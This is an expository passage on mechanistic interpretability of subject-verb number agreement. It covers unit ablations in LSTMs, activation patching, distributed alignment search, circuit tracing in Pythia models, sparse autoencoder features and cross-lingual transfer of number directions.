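Most of the interventions so far changed the hidden state along a direction, usually one found by a trained classifier. A more direct way to search an LSTM is to set each unit to zero in turn, rerun the agreement test, and restore the unit before testing the next. If accuracy drops, the network needed that unit. The researcher doesn't have to label any hidden states or guess how they encode number.

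In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues did this for all 1,300 units of Gulordava's English LSTM, the same network that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed and edited.

### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

They wrote seven sentence templates, from *the boy greets the guy* to *the boy near the car kindly greets the guy*, and filled them with words from short lists. Each combination of singular and plural nouns had 600 sentences. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around 50% when removed. The table shows some of the results, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

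| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 82.0% | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | – | 79.2% |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

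Removing unit 988 had large effects only with singular subjects, and removing unit 776 only with plural ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the singular unit and the plural unit. Removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 points when the verb directly followed the subject or when only *probably* or *most probably* came between them. When the three words *openly and deliberately* came between them, accuracy fell by 17 to 20 points, even though the phrase contains no noun. Distance alone therefore makes the network depend on these units to some extent.

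On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A search that used only these sentences would have missed the singular unit, which matters most when a plural noun follows a singular subject. If such sentences made up 5% of a test set, a 33-point drop on them would lower the overall score by less than two points. Researchers therefore need to score each type of sentence separately to find specialised units.

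Templates can also mislead, because the easy ones did not show how large the effect of removing unit 776 could be. About a third of the subjects in the full Wikipedia corpus are plural. If the same was true of the sentences tested here, and the damage was limited to plural subjects, removing the unit caused new errors on more than half of the sentences with plural subjects.

### From the subject to the verb

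A number unit has to store the subject's number, keep later nouns from overwriting it and output it in time for the verb. Lakretz and colleagues worked out how the LSTM's gates could do this, then plotted the gates' actual values and found nearly the same pattern. The table shows idealised values for the singular unit in *the boy near the cars greets*.

| | *boy* | *near* | *the* | *cars* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
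| Forget gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate value | −0.9 | any | any | any |
| Memory cell | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Output gate | any | any | any | 1 |

At *boy*, the forget gate clears the old content and the open input gate writes a negative value, which stands for "singular". Over the next three words, the forget gate stays at 1 and preserves this value, while the closed input gate keeps out the plural number of *cars*. The output gate opens at *cars*, just before the network predicts the verb.

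The unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative activation raises their probability. With the values in the table, the activation is $\tanh(-0.9) = -0.72$. If the weights were −2 for *greets* and +2 for *greet*, the unit would add $(-2 - 2) \times (-0.72) = 2.9$ to the log-odds of *greets* over *greet*, multiplying the odds by about 18.

After a plural subject, the singular unit's input gate stays closed and its memory cell is near zero. The same happens to the plural unit after a singular subject. This can explain why ablating each unit harmed agreement with only one kind of subject, because setting a unit to zero changes little if it is already near zero. The two units also inhibit each other. Both store their number as a negative value, and the weights from each unit to the other's input and forget gates are positive, so an active unit pushes the other's gates toward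 closing.

The real units differ from the ideal in that their input gates are still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. The partly open gates may also explain why the singular unit's memory falls below −1. The candidate value always lies between −1 and 1, so a single write to an empty cell could not produce a value below −1.

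### Units that follow the latest noun

Since the network handles easy sentences without either number unit, other units must also encode number. As described earlier, a classifier trained at the subject on all the other units gave reversed answers after the network read an attractor. Lakretz and colleagues repeated the test with each number unit alone, and the AUC stayed high throughout. The network thus has a short-range code that changes with each new noun, as well as a long-range code that keeps the subject's number past an attractor.

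They identified ten short-range units in the second layer. At the subject, each unit distinguished singular from plural with an AUC above 0.9, but it then switched to encoding the number of the second noun. Like the number units, these units had weights of opposite sign to singular and plural verb forms. No single one had stood out in the search, but removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

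The output layer adds up the contributions of all units, so in an attractor sentence the short-range units push toward the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong form. They suggested that the short-range units may then outweigh the long-range ones, but did not test this.

The two groups of units can't be the whole mechanism. If everything except the number units followed the nearest noun, removing the relevant number unit should have pushed accuracy on attractor sentences toward 0%. It fell only to around 50%, so something else must still have favoured the right verb in about half of them.

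### A unit that tracks the clause

The gates of a number unit must open and close at the right words, which requires some information about sentence structure. To look for the source of this information, Lakretz and colleagues used a kind of probe. They labelled each word with its syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In *Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, the depth rises to 6 at *teachers* and drops to 2 at *are*. Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so they sampled words to remove this correlation.

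A linear regression on the hidden states explained 85% of the variance in depth on new sentences. A few units had exceptionally large weights in the regression. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between, and its activation dropped sharply afterwards. None of the others showed such a clear pattern.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations from the average incoming weight), and its weights to their input gates are negative (−16.2 and −7.2). While unit 1150 is active, the number units therefore tend to keep their content and block new input. When its activity turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

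The causal evidence for this link is weaker than for the number units. Lakretz and colleagues removed the syntax units only as a group. Compared with removing 1,000 random groups of the same size, this significantly lowered performance on the Wikipedia sentences and on three of the four kinds of template sentence with an attractor in a phrase like *near the car*. The fourth was borderline ($p = 0.052$). They do not report the size of the drops or the effect of removing unit 1150 alone. Zeroing only that unit's four weights to the number units' input and forget gates would test the link directly.

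The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that the network implements a genuine syntax-based rule. The number units support this conclusion because they retain the subject's number even when other nouns follow it. Judging from the weights, unit 1150 plausibly controls the number units.

### Comparison with the diagnostic classifiers

Giulianelli and colleagues had inferred from their temporal generalisation matrix that the network uses a short-lived code for number at the subject and a longer-lasting one for the words after it. Both studies therefore found a lasting representation of number in the second layer. The number units, 776 and 988, probably supply much of the code that survived the attractor, but confirming this would require retraining the later classifiers without them.

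The two studies agree less well on the short-lived codes. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a classifier at the subject, and it did poorly on the words that followed, but the short-range code that Lakretz and colleagues found lasted until the next noun. The different measures may explain part of the difference, because a classifier's accuracy can drop sharply while its AUC stays high if the whole network's activity shifts after the subject.

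Ablation adds evidence of which units the network uses. Removing one particular unit harms agreement, whereas a classifier with weights on 650 units doesn't show which of them the network needs. The ablations also show that the network stores singular and plural in separate units, which a classifier trained to tell the two apart would not reveal.

The studies also suggest different causes for the network's errors. Giulianelli and colleagues traced an important part of the problem to the subject, but the long-range units are nearly always right, which suggests a conflict just before the verb. Both explanations could be correct, because Giulianelli and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences, which have many rare nouns and unclear subjects, while the templates contain only common nouns such as *boy*.

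### Singular as the default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes tested the account in another way in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits each hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from a chosen phrase and a remainder $\gamma_t$. The score of a verb form with output weights $w$ and constant $b$ then splits too:

$$w \cdot h_t + b = w \cdot \beta_t + w \cdot \gamma_t + b.$$

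The gates and tanh are nonlinear, so the effects of separate inputs don't add up to their combined effect. The method therefore credits each input with its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For inputs of 2 and 1, $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. The input of 2 contributes 0.964 if it is added first and 0.233 if it is added second, for an average of 0.60. The input of 1 gets the remaining 0.40.

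Jumelet and colleagues then chose the verb using only part of the score. The table shows accuracy on sentences like *the boy near the cars greets*. "Constants" are the terms $b$ in the LSTM's gates and candidate value, which are the same for every sentence.

| Subject, second noun | Full network | Subject only | Constants only | Subject, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
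| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The constants alone favour singular verbs in nearly every sentence. Plural verbs depend on the contribution of a plural subject, while singular verbs also get support from words that have no number. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network defaults to singular and needs evidence to predict a plural.

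This singular default lies in the constants of the LSTM layers, and frequency doesn't explain it. In the network's training text, the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular ones. The constants in the output layer lean toward plural, as expected from these counts.

The size of the effect depends on how the method divides credit. In an earlier version, which always added the constants first, accuracy without the constants was 14.3% for a singular subject with a plural attractor, compared with 60.5% in the table. Jumelet and colleagues reached the same conclusion with both versions. The decomposition accounts for an ordinary run using partial states that never occur in the network.

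The ablations independently support the idea that the network defaults to singular verbs. Without the singular unit, the network still did well on *the boy near the car greets*, where a singular default would be enough. Without the plural unit, accuracy on *the boys near the cars greet* fell to 78.3%, even though both nouns are plural. The singular unit seems to matter mainly when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry in transformers.

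### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search on 20 Italian LSTMs in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. One was Gulordava's, and the others had the same design but different random starting points. Unlike in English, the plural form of an Italian verb is different from its bare form, so singular and plural verbs are closer in frequency.

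This time, no single ablation brought any network down to chance. In Gulordava's Italian network, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy for a plural subject with a singular attractor from 94% to 75%. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top two together, then the top three, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy reached chance after two units were removed and fell to about 10% as more were removed, at which point the networks chose a singular verb nearly every time. Accuracy fell much less for singular subjects with a plural attractor, which fits the idea that the networks default to the singular.

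In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored and protected number in the way described for English. In seven of these, a single unit represented both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Using a few units with protective gates is therefore more general than having separate singular and plural units, which is a detail of one network. The networks also carried grammatical gender in a few units, but without a clear default.

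### Two subjects at once

If so few units carry number over long distances, a sentence with two unfinished long-distance agreements should cause trouble. Consider

> The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids …

The network reads *son* first, so the long-range units should store the number of *son* until *avoids*. The number of *girl* would then depend on the short-range units, which switch to plural at *fathers*. This account predicts errors on *loves* but not on *avoids*, even though *avoids* is much further from its subject.

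Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian network on such sentences and on three easier types. When one agreement finished before the next began, as in *the son says that the friend near the boy knows*, the network made almost no errors. With a short inner clause, as in *the son that the boy observes avoids*, it made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance. With the long inner clause, its accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance when *son* and *girl* differed in number. Unit 815 held the number of the outer subject throughout the inner clause.

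They then showed 61 Italian speakers the same types of sentence, one word every half second, and asked them to detect errors. People missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, as expected if they also relied on a small store for number. They were also expected to do worse when the inner clause was long, as the network did, but a long inner clause did not significantly increase the extra errors caused by mismatched subjects. On the hardest inner verbs, people remained just above chance.

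The experiment with people is weak evidence that they use a similar mechanism, because an established model of human memory retrieval also predicts more difficulty at the inner verb without assuming any number units. The test of the network is stronger, because the researchers used its units to predict where it would fail before looking for the failure.

A similar failure occurs in transformers, where competition for a few LSTM memory cells can't be the cause. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found that four transformers were nearly perfect on short inner clauses and below chance on long ones, which had only three more words.

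The comparison with people is also disputed. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière cites Lampinen's finding that people perform near chance the first few times they meet difficult nested sentences, even after training. In the Italian experiment, participants had 40 practice trials per session and feedback after every sentence, while the network had no comparable practice with the task.

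### What removing one unit at a time can miss

If two units carry the same information, the network may perform well without either one and fail only when both are removed. Ablating one unit at a time would then miss both. Testing every pair of 1,300 units would take 844,350 ablations, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test exhaustively. Removing the top-ranked units together, as in the Italian study, is practical but doesn't fully solve the problem, because redundant units can all rank low.

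In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues measured this kind of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. They found six neurons that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after *an*. To see how the six work together, they switched off nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers and removed every combination of the six. They measured the change in the predicted word probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

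| Neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But among the six neurons for *an*, the strongest could produce most of the group's effect alone, with a divergence of only 0.68 when the other five were removed. Removing only that neuron had almost no effect, so a search that removed one neuron at a time would have missed it.

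## Tracing number from subject to verb in transformers

In the English LSTM, a single unit could hold the subject's number until the verb. In a transformer, attention heads have to carry the information that *keys* is plural from its hidden state to that of the last word before the verb, where the model predicts *is* or *are*. To trace this path, researchers have to find the activations that encode number at the subject, the heads that carry it, and the activations that turn it into a preference for one verb form.

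### Copying activations between paired sentences

Most of this work uses activation patching, which copies activations from one sentence into another. The researcher

1. runs the model on *the keys to the cabinet* and stores its activations;
2. runs it on the partner sentence, *the key to the cabinet*;
3. replaces one activation in this second run with the stored activation from the same word and layer;
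4. lets the model continue and measures how far its preference moves from *is* toward *are*.

The two sentences differ only in the subject's number, so any difference between their activations comes from that change. The method needs no trained classifier. Unlike in the reversal experiments, the researcher doesn't have to choose how strong to make the edit, because the partner sentence determines it.

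The result of copying a state is known in advance at both ends of the network. Before the first layer, only the state at the subject differs, so copying it is the same as changing the word in the input. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the state at the last word, so copying that state gives exactly the partner's prediction. A researcher can swap whole states at each layer in between to see where number information leaves the subject and where it arrives. The next step is to swap smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head or the activation of one neuron.

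*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) gave an early neuron-level account of agreement in transformers. It measured how much of the effect of changing the subject's number passed through individual neurons. The models relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. They also seemed to have two distinct mechanisms for agreement, and used one or the other depending on the sentence's structure.

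### Learning the direction to swap

Copying the whole state at *keys* copies every way in which it differs from the state at *key*, including the identity of the word. Copying one neuron may capture only a small part of the number information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed, looks for a direction that can run across many neurons. If $a$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ is the state in the current run and $h_{\text{partner}}$ is the state at the same place in the partner sentence, the swap is

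$$h' = h + (a \cdot h_{\text{partner}} - a \cdot h)\,a.$$

The state moves along $a$ until its position matches the partner's, and its components perpendicular to $a$ don't change. For example, let $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h = (-1, 2)$ and $h_{\text{partner}} = (3, 1)$. The positions along $a$ are 1.0 and 2.6, so the state moves by 1.6 and becomes $(-1, 2) + 1.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.04, 3.28)$.

DAS starts with a random $a$ and keeps the model's weights frozen. Gradient descent then adjusts $a$ to minimise

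$$-\ln P(\text{partner's verb} \mid \text{the current sentence, with the swap})$$

over many pairs. A probe learns to predict a label from the hidden state, while DAS learns to change what the model predicts next.

Unlike reflection around zero, the swap also works in a model that marks only plural subjects, because it gives each subject its partner's score.

### Probe directions and DAS directions

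The same swap formula can use a direction from any source, which allows a direct comparison of probes with DAS. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) makes this comparison on nine Pythia models, which are left-to-right transformers with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, most of them adapted from the test suites of Hu and colleagues. Three tasks test subject-verb number, with pairs such as *the guard behind the managers* and *the guards behind the managers*.

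For each layer and each part of the sentence, they used 400 examples to find a direction by each method, then tested the swap on 100 others. Their score is the change in the log-probability gap, in natural logarithms:

$$\text{effect} = \ln\frac{P(\text{original verb})}{P(\text{partner's verb})}\ \text{before the swap} \;-\; \text{the same quantity after it}.$$

An effect of 5 means the swap multiplied the odds of the partner's verb by about 148. The table gives results for Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, on sentences with a prepositional phrase. The scores are for the best position in each layer, averaged over the layers.

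| Direction | Effect on the verb | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Linear probe | 4.78 | 6.26 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| First principal component | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Whole state copied | 4.91 | 6.27 |

Swapping the probe's direction had almost the same effect as copying the whole state. For agreement, a direction that a probe finds without access to the model's output can therefore carry most of the subject's influence on the verb. This supports the use of such directions in the erasure and reversal experiments.

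Two other methods for separating singular from plural worked less well. Linear discriminant analysis takes the difference between the class averages and corrects it for correlations between the entries of the state. Its direction had little effect, possibly because 400 examples are too few to estimate the correlations among 2,048 entries. The first principal component, the direction along which the states vary most, did even worse, so number is not what varies most between these sentences.

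The probes also needed a strong penalty on large weights. In Pythia-70m, the penalty raised the probes' average effect across all tasks from 1.72 to 2.70. Like the dropout probes that Tucker and colleagues used on BERT, these probes worked better for editing when their training discouraged reliance on a few entries.

DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state, so it can't just have isolated the part of the state that carries number. Its training rewards any direction that shifts the model's prediction toward the other verb form, even one that exaggerates the normal effect. To measure how much of the effect came from this flexibility, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They trained DAS to make the model produce the arbitrary words *dog* and *give* in place of the two verb forms, then subtracted the resulting effect from the original one.

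Across all 29 tasks in Pythia-1b, this reduced the average score for DAS from 10.74 to 3.34 and raised the average for probes from 3.66 to 4.24. Much of the advantage of DAS therefore came from its ability to force outputs unrelated to the grammar of the sentence. DAS even had some effect on two other grammatical tasks in a model with random weights.

The control is less reliable for agreement. Subtracting the control result can raise a score only if the swap moved the arbitrary words in the wrong direction. Also, *give* is a plural verb form, so an edit that really changes number should affect it. Both points make the size of the probe's lead over DAS in the last column hard to interpret, but the control still shows that a large effect from DAS is not enough evidence by itself.

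### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. They used 400 pairs of sentences such as *the guard near the doctors* and *the guards near the doctors* to find the components, then tested the circuit on 192 other pairs. The verbs were *is*, *was*, *has* and their plurals.

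They test a set of components in two ways. To measure its necessity, they replace its activations with their averages over many sentences. To measure its sufficiency, they swap in the activations from the partner sentence. Let $G$ be the average log-probability gap in favour of the original sentence's verb. Without an edit, $G$ was 3.48, meaning that the correct form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. With the partner sentence as input, the gap was −3.48. For the final circuit, the averages reduced the gap to 0.76, so

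$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%.$$

Swapping the same components moved the gap to −2.29, so

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{partner}}} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} = 83\%.$$

The swap therefore had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The rest of the model kept running as usual, so this doesn't mean that the circuit could choose the verb on its own.

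Sufficiency and necessity can differ. Schiffman reversed a model's choice of name by reflecting certain directions, but removing them did little harm, so they count as high in sufficiency and low in necessity.

Averages are a better replacement than zeros here because some neurons are active only for plural nouns, and setting those to zero would mark every noun as singular.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

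The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the last word before the verb. The table compares it with the larger set of components it was drawn from and with the attention head alone.

| Components | Gap with averages | Necessity | Gap with swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| All neurons in the same range of layers, and the head | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
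| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One dimension of the head | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The head's other 255 dimensions | 3.64 | −5% | 3.71 | −3% |

The larger set contains about 115,000 neurons, so the circuit has nearly the same effect with about one in 6,000 of them. Yao and colleagues also left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the set with those from random sentences. The gap averaged 3.68 when the random sentence's subject matched the original subject in number and 3.54 when it didn't. The neurons outside the circuit therefore carry very little information about the subject's number to the verb.

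The ten neurons at the subject lie in layers 1 to 12 and detect plural nouns. Yao and colleagues measured their activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words that aren't nouns. A typical neuron, in layer 5, had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words.

The attention head L13 H7 (layer 13, head 7, counting from zero) then copies the information to the last word. Its output there is a vector of 256 numbers, but DAS found a single direction that produces the head's whole effect. This direction scored higher than the full head because the other 255 dimensions slightly counteracted it.

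Of the eight neurons at the last word, three favour the correct verb. One of them is active after plural subjects and the other two after singular ones. Pythia-1b thus marks only plurals at the noun, but when it predicts the verb it has separate neurons for singular and plural, like the LSTM's two number units. The other five favour the wrong verb, and replacing all five with their averages widened the gap by 25%. It isn't clear why the model has them.

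### How the researchers chose the neurons

Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons at every word, and testing each one separately would be slow. Yao and colleagues first ranked them by an estimate that comes from a single gradient calculation:

$$\text{score} = \text{activation} \times \frac{\partial\, \text{gap}}{\partial\, \text{activation}}.$$

In a linear model, this is how much the gap would shrink if the neuron's activation were zero. A transformer isn't linear, so they computed the gradient on a version of the model in which each nonlinear step has a fixed slope.

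The score only suggests candidates, and such shortcuts can be unreliable. When Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for plural features in a smaller model,
their gradient search on one kind of sentence found only one of three features that made the model choose plural verbs when inserted at full strength. Yao and colleagues therefore judged the neurons by their effects in interventions.

They also added some neurons by hand. In earlier tests with DAS, they found that number lies along a single direction in each layer, but that the direction changes from layer to layer as the MLPs write new information. They picked neurons that write along these directions, which gave them 21 candidates in all, and then dropped the three that mattered least. They describe the procedure as a series of judgement calls and don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or best.

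The circuit isn't complete, either. The researchers left out the first MLP layer because removing its output at the subject hurt the model's predictions so much that they couldn't measure the layer's role in agreement separately. They suggest that this layer may construct the number information that the circuit then transports. The circuit also omits a second attention head that carries some of the signal, and all neurons at the preposition. By the end of training, L13 H7 took number from both the subject and the preposition, though the preposition had about half as much effect. Number therefore reaches the last word partly through another word, as it does in BERT.

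The circuit works on sentences that the researchers didn't use to find it. The table shows some of the results.

| Words before the verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 Wikipedia examples, such as *The origins of Imagism* | 73% | 82% |

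Sufficiency was 82% with new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verbs. The main failure came from adding an adverb, as in *the guard near the doctors often*, which lowered sufficiency to 42%. The model still handled these sentences well, so it must use other components for them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last word work only when that word ends a noun phrase.

### The circuit changes after the behaviour settles

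Pythia-1b learned agreement early in training. Yao and colleagues counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both. Up to step 512, the model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, much as Michaelov and Arnett found in related models, and got almost no pairs right. Its accuracy was 99.0% by step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps, although the average gap had grown slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48.

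Over the same period, the components behind this behaviour changed a great deal. In the table, each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The last column estimates how many top-ranked neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both measures.

| Training step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Subject neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% | 555 |
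| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The model first relied on two heads in its last layer and later mostly on one head two layers earlier. Of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000, 18 were still needed at the end. To find which head each neuron fed, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from that word at its original value. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons fed L15 H7, and by the end most of them fed L13 H7.

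Ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, followed a similar course from different random starting points. By step 2,000, their median accuracy was 96.9%. Between then and the end of training, the most important head changed in six versions, and the top three changed in all ten. In most versions, the number of neurons needed at the subject fell sharply, in one case from 462 to 6.

Two of the versions were exceptions. Their training loss had sudden jumps, and the number of neurons rose again at the same time. One of them ended with 255 neurons after having needed only 35. The count also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, it went back up for Pythia-1b at the end of training, probably because the final circuit depends more on neurons at the last word.

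These results limit how far any one circuit generalises, because two copies of the same model can choose verbs equally well using different heads, even if one is a later stage of the other. The overall procedure is more stable, since the models still encode number at the subject and use a few late heads to move it to the last word. Yao and colleagues say that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found the same for several tasks in Pythia models. They speculate that the early, spread-out circuit acts as a scaffold for the sparser one, but have no tested explanation. They studied only English and built the full 18-neuron circuit for only one model.

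### Neurons or learned features

Looking for single neurons assumes that single neurons have a clear role. Many respond to several unrelated things, and a property can also be spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this by rewriting the activations as a short list of features. Leaving out constants, the version that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia computes

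$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z.$$

The matrix $W_e$ turns the vector $h$ into scores for thousands of features. TopK sets all but the highest few scores to zero, and $W_d$ uses the scores that remain to build $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{h}$ and $h$.

With these features, Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes that number takes from the subject to the last word in phrases like *the man in the park*. On the direct route, an attention head copies number from the noun to the last word. On the other, number moves first to the word after the noun, here *in*, and then to the last word. This second route resembles the one through the preposition in Pythia-1b.

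In the indirect route, a feature at *in* normally suppresses another feature that favours plural verbs. A plural noun suppresses the feature at *in*, which makes a plural verb more likely. The most important effect of a plural noun was to weaken an output feature that selects singular verbs by default.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also measured how far swapping one feature at the noun moves the verb preference toward the partner's. This ratio is the same idea as sufficiency, but they calculated it separately for each direction of the swap. The table gives the ratio for the strongest feature in each model's word vectors, on sentences with a prepositional phrase.

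| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark worked better than adding it, but in Llama, adding it worked better. Of the features that affected the verb, only one, in Llama, was active for singular nouns. This is the main evidence that these models mark only the plural. The ten neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject in Pythia-1b, without using an autoencoder, also fit this pattern.

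Pythia-70M has several plural features for different kinds of nouns, including one mainly for people (*women*, *children*) and another mainly for objects (*lamps*, *trucks*). The two larger models each have one dominant plural feature.

The effect of inserting a feature can be misleading, though. One feature in Pythia-70M strongly favoured plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov added it at the last word of phrases like *the dogs that the cat sees*. But in ordinary runs, it tracked the number of *cat*, the noun inside the relative clause, not *dogs*, so the model wasn't using it to make the main verb agree with its subject. They concluded that a feature must also take clearly different values after singular and plural subjects in unedited runs.

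Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already used autoencoders to build agreement circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Yao and colleagues report that these circuits, in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, had fewer than 250 parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) then showed that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be just as small. The 18 neurons in Pythia-1b support this. However, 18 and 250 aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and the smaller circuit covers only one chosen route.

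If neurons and autoencoder features both give small circuits, neurons have an advantage because they are part of the model and don't depend on training a second network. Autoencoders also lose some information, and those for Pythia-70M mostly captured 80 to 90% of the variance in its activations. They did about as well on a version of the model with random weights, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the features matter to a trained model. However, agreement may be unusually easy for neurons, because some of them separate singular from plural almost perfectly. Neurons may do less well on properties that the model encodes across more of them.

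### The same direction in other languages

A multilingual model could learn agreement separately for each language or reuse the same components. In *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) identified an attention head in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that carries the subject's number in both English and Spanish. But the model could still encode number differently for each language within that head.

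Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with DAS. They learned a direction from sentences in one language, then swapped activations along it between sentences in another. For example, a direction learned from *the man near the cabinet* and *the men near the cabinet* should also change the Italian verb from *è* to *sono* when the value from *gli uomini* replaces the value from *l'uomo*. They studied fifteen languages and three grammatical constructions in four models with one to about three billion parameters. The agreement test covered twelve of the languages, leaving out Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

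In all four models, directions transferred between languages significantly better than in two controls. One control paired the sentences with arbitrary words such as *dog* and *give*. The other applied the direction for one construction to another, such as the choice between *he* and *she*. Within a language, the effect was strongest at the subject in early layers and at later words in later layers, as expected if information about number moves toward the verb.

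Boguraev and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all pairs of languages and found that greater grammatical distance predicted weaker transfer at every position they tested. For number agreement, belonging to the same language family made a significant difference only at some positions and in some models. In the one model where the researchers could check, the amount of training text in a language was only weakly related to how well its directions transferred.

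The directions might have matched translations of particular words, such as *man* and *uomo*, without encoding number in general. As evidence against this, Boguraev and colleagues report that the directions also worked when they replaced *is* and *are* with *has* and *have*. That control changes only the verbs, though, so it is weak evidence about the nouns. The link with grammatical similarity is better evidence, but grammatically similar languages also tend to share more related words and more of the tokens that the models split text into. The study had too few languages to separate these influences.

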